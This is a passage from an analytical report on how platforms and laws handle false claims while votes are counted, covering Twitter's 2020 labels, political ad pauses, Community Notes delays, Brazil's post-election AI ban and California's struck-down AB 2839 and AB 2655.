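| Warning screen | A labelled post from a US political figure, from an account with over 100,000 followers, or with high engagement | Readers had to tap through, and could share it only by adding a comment |
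| Removal | A call to interfere with voting or with the results, for instance by violence | Twitter took it down |

Twitter planned to label claims about the results of the 2020 US presidential election from election night until the inauguration. The day before the vote, it named nine news organisations, including the Associated Press and Fox News, and exempted posts that cited their projections (Twitter, 2020). According to Fortune (2020), the labels applied to candidates, campaigns, accounts with more than 100,000 followers and posts with 25,000 likes or shares. A false result posted by a little-known user could therefore be labelled only after it had reached a large audience.

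The rule suited an unfinished count because moderators did not need to know who had won. They could label a victory claim at 11 p.m. because nobody had called the race. A labelled claim could still be true. A Biden supporter who announced on 5 November that Biden had won would have broken the rule, even though news organisations called the race for him two days later.

Stories about the count were harder to judge, because no news organisation had a team for settling questions such as what was inside a case on a wagon in Detroit. Twitter's wider policy covered misleading claims about elections, but the company did not label Steven Crowder's clip about the wagon.

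### What happened to the labelled posts

MPR News' *Twitter keeps some measures it says slowed election misinformation* (2020) reported the company's figures for 27 October to 11 November. The labelled posts made up 0.2 per cent of all tweets about the election, which implies about 150 million election tweets in total. That percentage doesn't show how many misleading posts Twitter missed. Of the people who saw a labelled post, 74 per cent saw it after Twitter added the label, so about a quarter saw it without one. Users quoted labelled posts 29 per cent less, which Twitter attributed to the prompt.

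Twitter also slowed sharing for everyone by inviting users to add a comment before they retweeted a post. In a review published after the vote, Twitter (2020) reported that plain retweets fell by 23 per cent and posts with a comment rose by 26 per cent, for a net fall in sharing of 20 per cent. These figures imply that about 94 of every 100 shares were plain retweets before the change, so the prompt removed about 22 of those and added fewer than two posts with a comment.

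This friction applied to every post, so it presumably slowed corrections as well as rumours. It did not make people more thoughtful either, since 45 per cent of the additional comments were a single word. Twitter dropped the prompt in mid-December.

The main independent evidence concerns one prominent user, Donald Trump. *Twitter flagged Donald Trump's tweets with election misinformation* follows his posts from 1 November 2020 until Twitter suspended him on 8 January 2021, using a 10 per cent sample of all tweets. The paper compares posts that Twitter left alone, posts it labelled and posts on which it blocked likes, replies and plain retweets.

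The posts Twitter blocked had been spreading faster than the others, but their retweets stopped growing once it acted, on average within an hour. Labelled posts spread further and for longer than posts without labels. This does not prove that the labels made posts spread more, since Twitter may have labelled the posts most likely to spread anyway, and those posts might have spread even further without a label. A label may also make readers less likely to believe a post they share, which retweet counts don't measure.

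People posted the Trump messages that Twitter had blocked more often than his other messages on Facebook, Instagram and Reddit. The Reddit forums where the blocked messages appeared had over five times as many followers as those where his other messages appeared. Users may have been protesting against the block or getting round it, or these may have been Trump's most popular claims. On Instagram, however, the blocked messages received the fewest likes and comments.

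By the morning of 7 November, Twitter had labelled 16 of the 43 tweets Trump had posted since the election, according to KVIA's *Twitter says it labeled 300,000 tweets around the election*. News organisations projected Biden's victory that day. MPR News reported that by 12 November Twitter had stopped putting warning screens on Trump's posts, though it still labelled many of them. Twitter dropped the screens, its strictest treatment, just as rumours about voting machines were going viral. A rule about premature claims is of little use once a winner is known and the loser refuses to accept the result.

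### Pauses on political advertising

Facebook also planned to label premature claims of victory in 2020, according to WHYY's *Twitter expands warning labels to slow spread of election misinformation*. Its other measure for the count was to stop selling political advertisements when polls closed, to "reduce opportunities for confusion or abuse", The Washington Times (2020) reported. Google had already announced a similar pause, according to Bergen's (2020) *Google to pause political ads on election day after polls close*.

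Both companies kept their pauses longer than expected and reimposed them for several weeks after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, according to Axios' *Google, Meta lift election ad bans* (2024). The table adds the later pauses, including the 2026 one described in Greenwood's *Meta Is Freezing Political Ads Before Election Day. Here's What to Know* (2026).

| Election | Company | Advertisements affected | Dates |
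|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Facebook | All US political advertisements | From the close of polls, then extended |
| 2020 | Google | Any about the candidates, the election or its outcome | From the close of polls, then extended |
| 2024 | Meta | New political advertisements only | From a week before the vote to 7 November |
| 2024 | Google | Any about US elections | From the close of polls to 11 November |
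| 2026 | Meta | New political advertisements only | From 27 October to the end of Election Day, as planned |

Meta's 2026 freeze was due to end at 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on 3 November, four hours after California's polls closed. Its stated purpose was to prevent claims made too late for opponents to answer before the vote, not claims about the count. The 2024 freeze had the same planned end, but Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that Meta extended it on the eve of the vote to prevent confusion during the count.

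A pause on political advertising stops a candidate from paying to promote a false claim of victory, and stops anyone from paying to show a misleading clip to voters in the one county where a race is undecided. A freeze on new advertisements still allows some misleading advertising, because an advertiser can launch a vague warning about fraud beforehand and keep it running. But under Meta's rules the advertiser can't change the wording or the targeting, so the advertisement can't mention events from that night, such as a van arriving at a counting centre.

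Hardly any of the rumours in these elections needed paid advertising to spread. Charlie Kirk's post about Arizona's tabulators, the chart of Harris's "missing" votes and the false claim of an FBI raid on a Houston warehouse were all ordinary posts. Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the European Union in October 2025 because of a new EU regulation, but Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) stressed that politicians and everyone else could still post about politics. TikTok doesn't allow political advertisements, though influencers still have sway there, according to Pitt Cyber's *Social Media Election Policy Tracker*. Misleading clips of Taiwan's 2024 count spread from TikTok without advertising.

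A short pause in political ads does little harm, which is probably the best argument for it. A long one can hinder campaigns with another vote ahead, such as those of the Senate candidates who faced runoffs in Georgia in January 2021. It can also stop election offices from buying ads that explain a slow count, unless the company exempts them.

### The rules for the 2026 midterms

The rules that Meta and Google described most precisely for 2026 protected voting, and they mattered much less after voting ended. Meta (2026) promised to remove false information about when, where and how to vote. *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, by Google vice president Richardson (2026), describes a similar ban on YouTube. Neither statement mentions false claims about who won, and Google's does not mention an advertising pause after the polls close.

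The TikTok plans summarised in *TikTok outlines US election preparations* (Hutchinson, 2026) were broader but vaguer. The table leaves out X, which relied mainly on user-written notes.

| Platform | Plans that could apply to a count | AI-made media |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Instagram and Threads | Remove posts that could lead to physical harm or interfere with elections | Label what Meta detects, and require users to disclose realistic AI video and audio |
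| YouTube | Ban content that misleads voters about democratic processes | Require creators to disclose it, and add some labels automatically |
| TikTok | Monitor false information and influence operations more closely, and offer an election information centre | Monitor misleading AI content more closely |

Meta's rule on physical harm could cover a call to storm a counting hall, but a post that only accused the people inside of cheating would probably stay up. The AI labels would have done little about the rumours documented around the midterms, since none is known to have used synthetic media.

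The largest change since 2020 was in who checks claims. Meta used to pay professional fact-checkers, and until 2024 it showed some posts to fewer people while it waited for their verdict. In 2025 it replaced fact-checkers with Community Notes in the United States, and it made notes central to its plans for 2026, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Meta Will Continue Banning New Political Ads Before Election Day*. X had used notes for years and had added AI programs that write them alongside volunteers.

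Political Wire's *The Election Lies Are Already Starting On X* (2026) quotes the journalist Will Oremus, who called the system "stubbornly incapable" of dealing with most election falsehoods. He also pointed out that X was where Trump's supporters looked for examples of fraud, and that Trump had offered a million dollars for tips that led to a conviction.

### How a note becomes visible

On X, contributors need an account with a six-month history and a verified phone number, as Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025) explained in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*. They first rate other people's notes and earn the right to write their own by rating well. A new note has the status "needs more ratings", and only contributors can see it. It needs at least five ratings before X will consider showing it to everyone, and people with different viewpoints must also find it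 helpful.

X does not ask contributors which party they support. Its software infers their viewpoints from how they have rated other notes, using a model that can be written roughly as:

expected rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for most of its good ratings and the estimate of its helpfulness stays low. Suppose 70 raters lean one way and 30 the other. Note A appeals to 90 per cent of the larger group and 10 per cent of the smaller, so 66 people find it helpful. Note B appeals to 60 per cent of each group, so 60 people find it helpful. Note A would win a simple vote, but this model gives B the higher score. Meta describes a similar test that requires agreement among people who usually disagree.

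The design stops a majority from using notes to attack its opponents, but it also makes notes hardest to publish when the two sides disagree most, as they do over claims of a stolen election. Only 11.5 per cent of the 1.8 million notes that Razuvayevskaya and colleagues examined reached agreement on publication. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of research on the system, cites a finding that 91 per cent of posts with at least one proposed note never had one published.

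### Notes during a count that lasts hours

The notes that succeed usually come late. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that they appeared 65.7 hours after the original post on average. At that pace, a rumour posted when polls close at 8 p.m. on a Tuesday would get its note early on Friday afternoon. A few very slow notes may pull this average up, so medians are a better guide. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), a study of about 30,000 notes on health, found a median of 10.4 hours between a misleading post and its first note, and another 7.2 hours before a verdict.

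If someone had posted the Detroit wagon video at 3 a.m., a note written and rated at roughly that pace would have appeared at about 8:30 that evening, when workers had almost finished counting. Even if an AI program had written the note at once, the ratings would have taken until after 10 that morning. *Better with Experience* (2026), a study of AI-written health notes, also points out that faster writing does not shorten the wait for ratings. And nobody could have written the correct note at 3 a.m. without knowing who the man with the wagon was.

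Attention moves much faster than this. YouTube (2026) reported that viewing of midterm livestreams peaked at 10:19 p.m. Eastern time on election night. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* cites research finding that only 13.5 per cent of the notes later judged helpful are attached by the time a post on X has had half its eventual attention. Only 9 per cent of posts with a proposed note ever get a published one, so if both figures hold for the same posts, about one in 80 of them has a visible note by that point. None of these studies measured notes about a count in progress, which could attract more raters or more disagreement.

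Notes are more useful when the count lasts for days, or when a rumour returns after the result. Earlier research cited by Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that a published note cuts sharing by about half. The false story about federal agents seizing voting machines was still on X after two days, so even a note published at the median pace could have reached people. A count as long as Honduras's in 2025 would leave time for notes on many false claims.

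Notes also depend partly on the professional fact-checkers they replaced at Meta, since about a third of notes on X cite a fact-checking source. If platforms stop paying fact-checkers and fewer stay in business, the volunteers who write notes will have less to cite when a new rumour appears.

Ordinary replies arrive sooner than Community Notes. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that 99.3 per cent of posts that later carried notes had at least one reply checking the facts within two hours, but so did 79 per cent of a comparison group with no notes or requests for notes. A single such reply is therefore of little use as a signal. A large number might justify a closer look. By the time volunteers typically wrote the first note, posts that later carried notes had a median of 15.5 such replies, compared with four in the comparison group.

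### The danger of removing true reports

The main free-expression objection to stronger action is that some alarming early reports are true. A platform that removed every unconfirmed report would have removed those about rejected ballots in Arizona, missing tally sheets in Honduras and lost voter lists in Yunlin when the public most needed to know. Waiting for official confirmation also favours whoever runs the count, because officials may be the last to confirm their own mistakes.

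Platforms also make mistakes when they enforce much clearer rules. On 17 October 2026, during a major push for early voting, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an anti-Trump protest coalition, for several hours. Discussing the case in *Social Media When Elections Are Close*, McSherry (2026), of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues that perfect moderation at this scale is impossible but that powerful platforms still have to come reasonably close. A Florida Senate candidate and the campaign of Brazil's president, Lula, also faced restrictions that autumn, and Meta blamed errors in its systems each time, according to Wallace (2026) in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*. If Meta had made the same mistake on election night, the count might have finished before an appeal succeeded the next morning.

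Platforms have options between removing a post and ignoring it, such as labelling it. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Twitter says it labeled 0.2% of all election-related tweets as disputed* (2020), the legal scholar evelyn douek called Twitter's 2020 measures the first big experiment of this kind and thought the early results promising. A label reading "officials have not confirmed this" lets a true report keep circulating, and the platform can take the label off within minutes if the report is confirmed. But the evidence from Trump's posts gives little reason to expect that labels alone will stop a popular claim from spreading.

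A platform could instead leave a post up but stop recommending it to strangers until someone has checked it. In *There is No Universal Election Integrity Playbook for Platforms*, Corbeil and Ferentinos (2026) argue that election teams should examine how a product distributes information before they decide what to prohibit, because the same false claim spreads differently in a video feed and a private chat. The effect of slowing recommendation is hard to judge from the 2020 evidence. When Twitter stopped recommending posts that a user's contacts had liked, it found no significant change in the amount of misinformation. Posts abruptly stopped spreading when Twitter put warning screens on them, but it also stopped recommending those posts and limited sharing, so nobody can tell how much each measure contributed.

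Links to official results avoid most of the free-expression problem because they add information and leave users' posts alone. In 2026 Google supplied live results from the Associated Press. Such results can directly counter a false claim of victory, but not a rumour about a suitcase or a broken scanner. A link to an election authority's site helps only while the site works, and Honduras's often did not.

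## Laws that cover the days after voting: Brazil and California

In 2026 Brazil banned new AI-made content that uses a candidate's or public figure's image, voice or statements, from 72 hours before the end of an election until 24 hours after it. California passed a law in 2024 that restricted some kinds of deceptive media for 60 days after a vote, but a federal judge blocked most of it within about two weeks and struck it down in 2025. Most deepfake laws don't apply after voting ends. South Korea's ban runs from 90 days before an election to election day, and a 2019 Texas law covers the 30 days before one.

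### Brazil's "technological silence"

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) writes the detailed election rules, runs the count and judges disputes about both. Its seven members unanimously adopted the AI ban on 2 March 2026, in *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026). The ban covers both free and paid posts, even if they are labelled as AI-made. Voting normally ends at 5 p.m. on a Sunday, so on a literal reading the ban runs from 5 p.m. on Thursday to 5 p.m. on Monday.

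Judge Kassio Nunes Marques, who drafted the resolution, wrote that the ban would prevent "unwelcome surprises" at the most critical point of the election. A fake confession by a candidate on the Friday would leave opponents little time to answer. Another judge, Dias Toffoli, called the period a "technological silence" in the TSE's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026).

The ban is narrower than that name suggests. It would cover a cloned voice of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, the president, conceding defeat, but not an AI video of an unknown poll worker tampering with a voting machine. It also applies only to new content, so it would not cover a fake posted on the Wednesday. *Eleitores gerados por IA fazem campanha no TikTok* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in August that videos in which AI-generated "voters" announced their choice for president had 7.4 million views. Invented people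 are neither candidates nor public figures, so the ban would not have stopped new videos of this kind on election night.

Platforms must remove banned content immediately, on their own initiative or when a court orders it, but the resolution sets no number of hours. A platform that fails to act can share liability with the person who posted the content, and courts can add daily fines. If the technical evidence is too hard for the accuser to obtain, a judge may make the accused show how they used AI and that the information is true. In a companion resolution, the TSE (2026) treats unlawful synthetic content as misuse of the media and, in some circumstances, as abuse of political and economic power. Under Brazilian law, a candidate can lose the office for such misuse or abuse.

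### A wider rule on claims about the voting system

Another part of the March resolution, more relevant to rumours about a count, requires platforms to take down information that discredits the electronic voting system if it is false or lacks "technical proof", without waiting for a court order. Platforms must tell the user why and allow an appeal, and the user can also ask a court to restore the post.

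This rule covers plain text and genuine footage as well as AI fakes, and its text sets no 24-hour limit. The same rule in the United States would have applied to the claim that Democrats broke Westchester's scanners, which no deepfake law could cover. In Honduras, it might also have applied to true reports, such as the first ones about missing tally sheets, because only officials and their contractor could have supplied technical proof at that point.

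Platforms must also remove copies that are identical or "substantially equivalent" to a post that a court has banned. This helps against rumours that people keep reposting, but it could also lead platforms to remove a journalist's report that includes the same clip to debunk it. The resolution exempts messages sent privately or in restricted groups, so a false story can keep circulating there after platforms remove the public copies.

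Courts can draw on existing fact-checks when they decide what is false. Under the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732*, from the previous election cycle, the court publishes verdicts reached independently by fact-checking organisations that have agreements with it. Judges may use these verdicts to assess whether a candidate took enough care before spreading a claim.

### Why one day may be enough in Brazil

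Brazilians vote on electronic machines. When voting ends, each machine prints a report of its totals, and staff post a copy at the polling place and send the data to the court, which adds up the results. Officials have no postal ballots to open or signatures to compare. In the 2022 runoff, Lula beat Jair Bolsonaro by only 50.9 to 49.1 per cent, yet the court announced the result the same day, as PolitiFact reported.

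The runoff of 25 October 2026, between Lula and Jair Bolsonaro's son Flávio, was a harder test. Some voters had trouble finding transport, and the Supreme Court extended voting by two hours, to 7 p.m. Results had been due from 5 p.m., according to Jordão's *AO VIVO* (2026). The TSE stopped publishing the votes it had already received, and Brasil de Fato's *TSE retoma apuração dos resultados do segundo turno; acompanhe* (2026) reports that it resumed at 7 p.m. Nunes Marques, by then the TSE's president, said voting hours had never been extended before. He confirmed Lula's re-election that night, according to Senado Notícias' *Presidente do TSE confirma reeleição de Lula e faz balanço do pleito* (2026).

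The interruption resembled Bolivia's in 2019, but it lasted at most two hours rather than almost a day, and anyone could check its cause. Lula's win was also clear enough for Nunes Marques to call it "expressive". If the 24 hours ran from the extended close of polls, the AI ban continued for more than 19 hours after Senado Notícias reported the confirmed result.

The same ban would expire far too soon in places with slower counts. In California's June 2026 primary, it would have ended on the evening of 3 June, six days before the last valid ballots could arrive. In Honduras in 2025, it would have ended on 1 December, 23 days before officials declared the result.

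Even Brazil's ban covers the wait for a result better than the losing side's reaction. Jair Bolsonaro's supporters knew on election night that he had lost, and they stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace 70 days later, on 8 January 2023. A 60-day rule like California's would have expired ten days before the attack.

### How the court used its powers in October

The documented orders before the runoff mostly concerned ordinary campaign attacks, and only some involved AI. In mid-October a judge ordered the removal of posts that reused a video from another occasion and presented it as a pro-Lula rally, according to Agência Brasil's *TSE manda retirar post falso sobre uso de droga em ato pró-Lula* (2026). On 21 October Nunes Marques suspended posts with artificial content after Lula's campaign complained about 32 profiles, according to Agência Brasil's *Nunes Marques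 suspende postagens ilegais contra campanha de Lula* (2026). The 72-hour period began the next day, so that order must have rested on other rules.

The order most closely related to vote counting came on 23 October, inside the 72 hours. The court told a channel of Flávio Bolsonaro's to remove a false audio recording about poll workers that alleged vote fraud. Girotto (2026), in *TSE manda retirar áudio falso sobre mesários de canal de Flávio*, reported that people had already shared it about 25,000 times and that the fine could reach 100,000 reais an hour. At that rate, a day's delay would cost 2.4 million reais, which gives a platform or campaign a strong reason to act before the count is over. Girotto does not say that AI made the recording. A ban on synthetic voices might not have helped, because a person can record a false accusation with a phone.

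The court also barred the congressman Nikolas Ferreira and the influencer Pablo Marçal from publishing false content until the election, or face a 100,000-real fine, according to Bahia Notícias' *TSE proíbe Nikolas e Marçal de publicarem conteúdo falso até a eleição*. An order with that end date lapses just as the count begins. Terra's *Eleições 2026* (2026) reported that on election night Marçal and Flávio's brother Eduardo celebrated a comeback by Flávio before he lost. Celebrating early is not necessarily lying, since a partial count can look promising for the eventual loser. But Twitter's 2020 rule on premature victory claims could have covered a post announcing that Flávio had won, while Brazil's AI ban would have applied only if the post was made with AI.

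There is less evidence of how well the platforms complied. In a case that Lula's campaign brought against Flávio's, the court gave Meta and X 24 hours to explain their rules on AI and political content, according to Bahia Notícias' *TSE dá 24 horas para Meta e X explicarem regras sobre IA*. The court had to ask for these rules shortly before the vote, so it could not yet have known whether the companies were following them.

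Judges also had to decide what counts as a deepfake. Flávio's party convention had featured AI-generated images of his father, who was in prison for leading a coup attempt, endorsing his campaign. AP (2026) reported that the court set a new standard in that case on 1 September. According to Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026), content is a deepfake only if it alters someone's image or voice and is realistic enough to pass for a real recording, and the ban applies only to election propaganda. Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026) reported that the ruling could affect more than 50 other cases, including ones about invented polls and simulated endorsements.

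This standard leaves room for obvious caricature. An August decision by the TSE had similarly held that realistic synthetic images of public figures without the required label raise a question of transparency and not just of protected political criticism. But the 72-hour ban mentions neither realism nor satire. Read literally, it would forbid a new, labelled AI cartoon of a candidate the day before the vote, unless judges apply the September standard there too.

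### Criticism of the court

In *Regras do TSE para IA e redes estão sendo aplicadas contra jornalistas*, an article in a conservative newspaper, Desideri (2026) argued that rules written for AI and social media were being used against reporters and news outlets, and that this endangered free expression. ARTIGO 19 (2026), the Brazilian branch of an international free-expression group, considered the March rules' new due-process duties for platforms an improvement but listed the 72-hour and 24-hour ban among its reservations and problems.

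The most serious difficulty is that the TSE runs the count, wrote the rule against false accusations about it, and can order the removal of posts that accuse the court of miscounting. Its judges may be right every time and still fail to convince people who think the court is part of the fraud. In the 2023 Brazilian experiment by Carey and colleagues, facts from the same court reduced belief in fraud, but participants read an explanation and did not see the court delete a post.

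In the court's defence, Brazil had good reason to treat attacks on its voting system as more than offensive speech. A defeated president's claims about the machines preceded an attempted coup, and private companies had no duty to stop such claims spreading. A specialised court can also rule within a day, before a dispute over a fast count becomes irrelevant. The resolution also includes some limits, requiring judges to say how long a profile will be suspended and allowing platforms acting on their own to delete only fake or automated profiles.

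### California's 60 days

California's AB 2839 was aimed more directly at rumours about counting. It banned knowingly distributing, with malice, an election communication that contained certain materially deceptive content. "Malice" meant knowing that the content was false or recklessly disregarding the truth. The content had to be audio or visual media digitally created or altered so that a reasonable person would take it for an authentic record.

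For fakes of candidates, the law applied for 120 days before an election. For two other subjects it continued until 60 days afterwards:

- an election official shown doing or saying something in the course of official duties that never happened
- a voting machine, ballot, polling site or other election equipment shown in a materially false way

In both cases the fake had to be likely to undermine confidence in the outcome. An AI video of a Los Angeles clerk shredding ballots would have met this description, but Brazil's ban might not have covered it, because a clerk is unlikely to count as a public figure. The sixty-day period would also have covered California's whole count and its certification. But California's law did not cover real videos with false captions, so it would not have applied to most of the rumours from Detroit and Phoenix.

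Its companion, AB 2655, required platforms with at least a million users in California to provide a way to report deceptive election content, respond to each report within 36 hours and remove the worst content within 72 hours. For content about election officials, the removal duty also lasted until 60 days after the vote. Removal within three days is reasonably quick when the count takes a month, but too slow if a crowd forms outside a counting hall overnight.

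### *Kohls v. Bonta*

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice described her as a "diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it. Governor Gavin Newsom said such a video should be illegal, and signed both bills on 17 September. Kohls sued that day. The docket of *Kohls v. Bonta* lists a tweet by Newsom as the first exhibit to Kohls's complaint. X and the satirical site the Babylon Bee also challenged the laws.

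AB 2839 allowed satire only with a label identifying it as manipulated, in text as large as the largest on the screen. On a video like Kohls's, the label could have filled the picture, making the parody less effective.

On 2 October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked almost all of AB 2839, leaving a disclosure rule for audio. He applied strict scrutiny, under which a state that restricts speech for its content must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Mendez accepted that honest elections matter, but found that the law reached far more speech than it needed to. It let almost anyone who received a video sue its maker, and the state could have relied on rebuttals and on narrower laws against defamation and fraud. The ruling came five weeks before the vote, so the law's main provisions were never tested during a count.

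In August 2025 Mendez held that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment. He also struck down AB 2655, but under Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, which protects platforms from being treated as the publisher of what their users post and overrides conflicting state laws. He therefore did not decide whether AB 2655 also violated the First Amendment. Congress could remove the Section 230 obstacle by amending that law, but neither Congress nor a state can pass a law that overrides the constitutional objection to AB 2839.

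Mendez's view that rebuttal works is more convincing for a campaign than for the night of a count, when corrections often arrive late. Still, AB 2655 would not have been much faster than a correction, and AB 2839 required a lawsuit. California was asking for a large exception to free speech, even though the remedy would often have come too late.

### Who decides, and how fast

| | Brazil's AI ban | Brazil's voting-system rule | AB 2839 | AB 2655 |
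|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time after the vote | 24 hours | No limit stated | 60 days for officials and equipment | 60 days for officials |
| Material | New AI content using candidates or public figures | Any false or unproven claim | Deceptive digital audio or visuals | Deceptive digital audio or visuals |
| Who decides first | Platform or electoral court | Platform | Ordinary court | Platform |
| Speed | Immediate | No number of hours | Priority in court, but no fixed deadline | 72 hours after a report |
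| Satire | No stated exception | No stated exception | Allowed with a large label | Exempt |
| Who is liable | Poster and platform | Poster and platform | Distributor, not the platform | Platform |

Making platforms liable gets them to act faster, but it also gives them a reason to remove anything doubtful. A company in Brazil may be fined for every hour it leaves a false claim up, but if it deletes a true report, it usually faces only an appeal after the count is over. Section 230 has the opposite bias, since it helps true reports stay online but also protects platforms that leave forged ones up.

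American courts also distrust any law that lets officials judge criticism of themselves. AB 2839 would have let election officials sue over fakes that showed them misbehaving. A dishonest official could have used the same right to frighten someone who had filmed real misconduct, because even a defendant who wins has to pay a lawyer and wait for the case to end. The requirement to prove malice reduced that danger but didn't remove it. In a close count, the people best placed to expose an error are often partisan observers with few resources, as they were in Taiwan.

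The same objection has since been raised against a milder law in Montana, which required disclaimers on negative political advertisements containing AI content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). In September 2026 Judge Susan Watters sided with a political action committee accused of breaking the law, Hansen reported in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. If a duty to label negative advertisements is likely to fail, a state would have even more trouble defending a duty to delete posts. There are no federal rules on AI in elections and no consensus among the states, according to Shapanka in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*.

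A limit on paid promotion might be easier to defend, since it leaves people free to speak. *Propaganda eleitoral na Internet* (2024) describes a Brazilian ban on paying to circulate election propaganda online from 48 hours before a vote to 24 hours after it. Officials can enforce the ban using the platforms' sales records, without having to judge what is true or whether AI was involved. But like the advertising pauses at Meta and Google, it does not cover unpaid posts.
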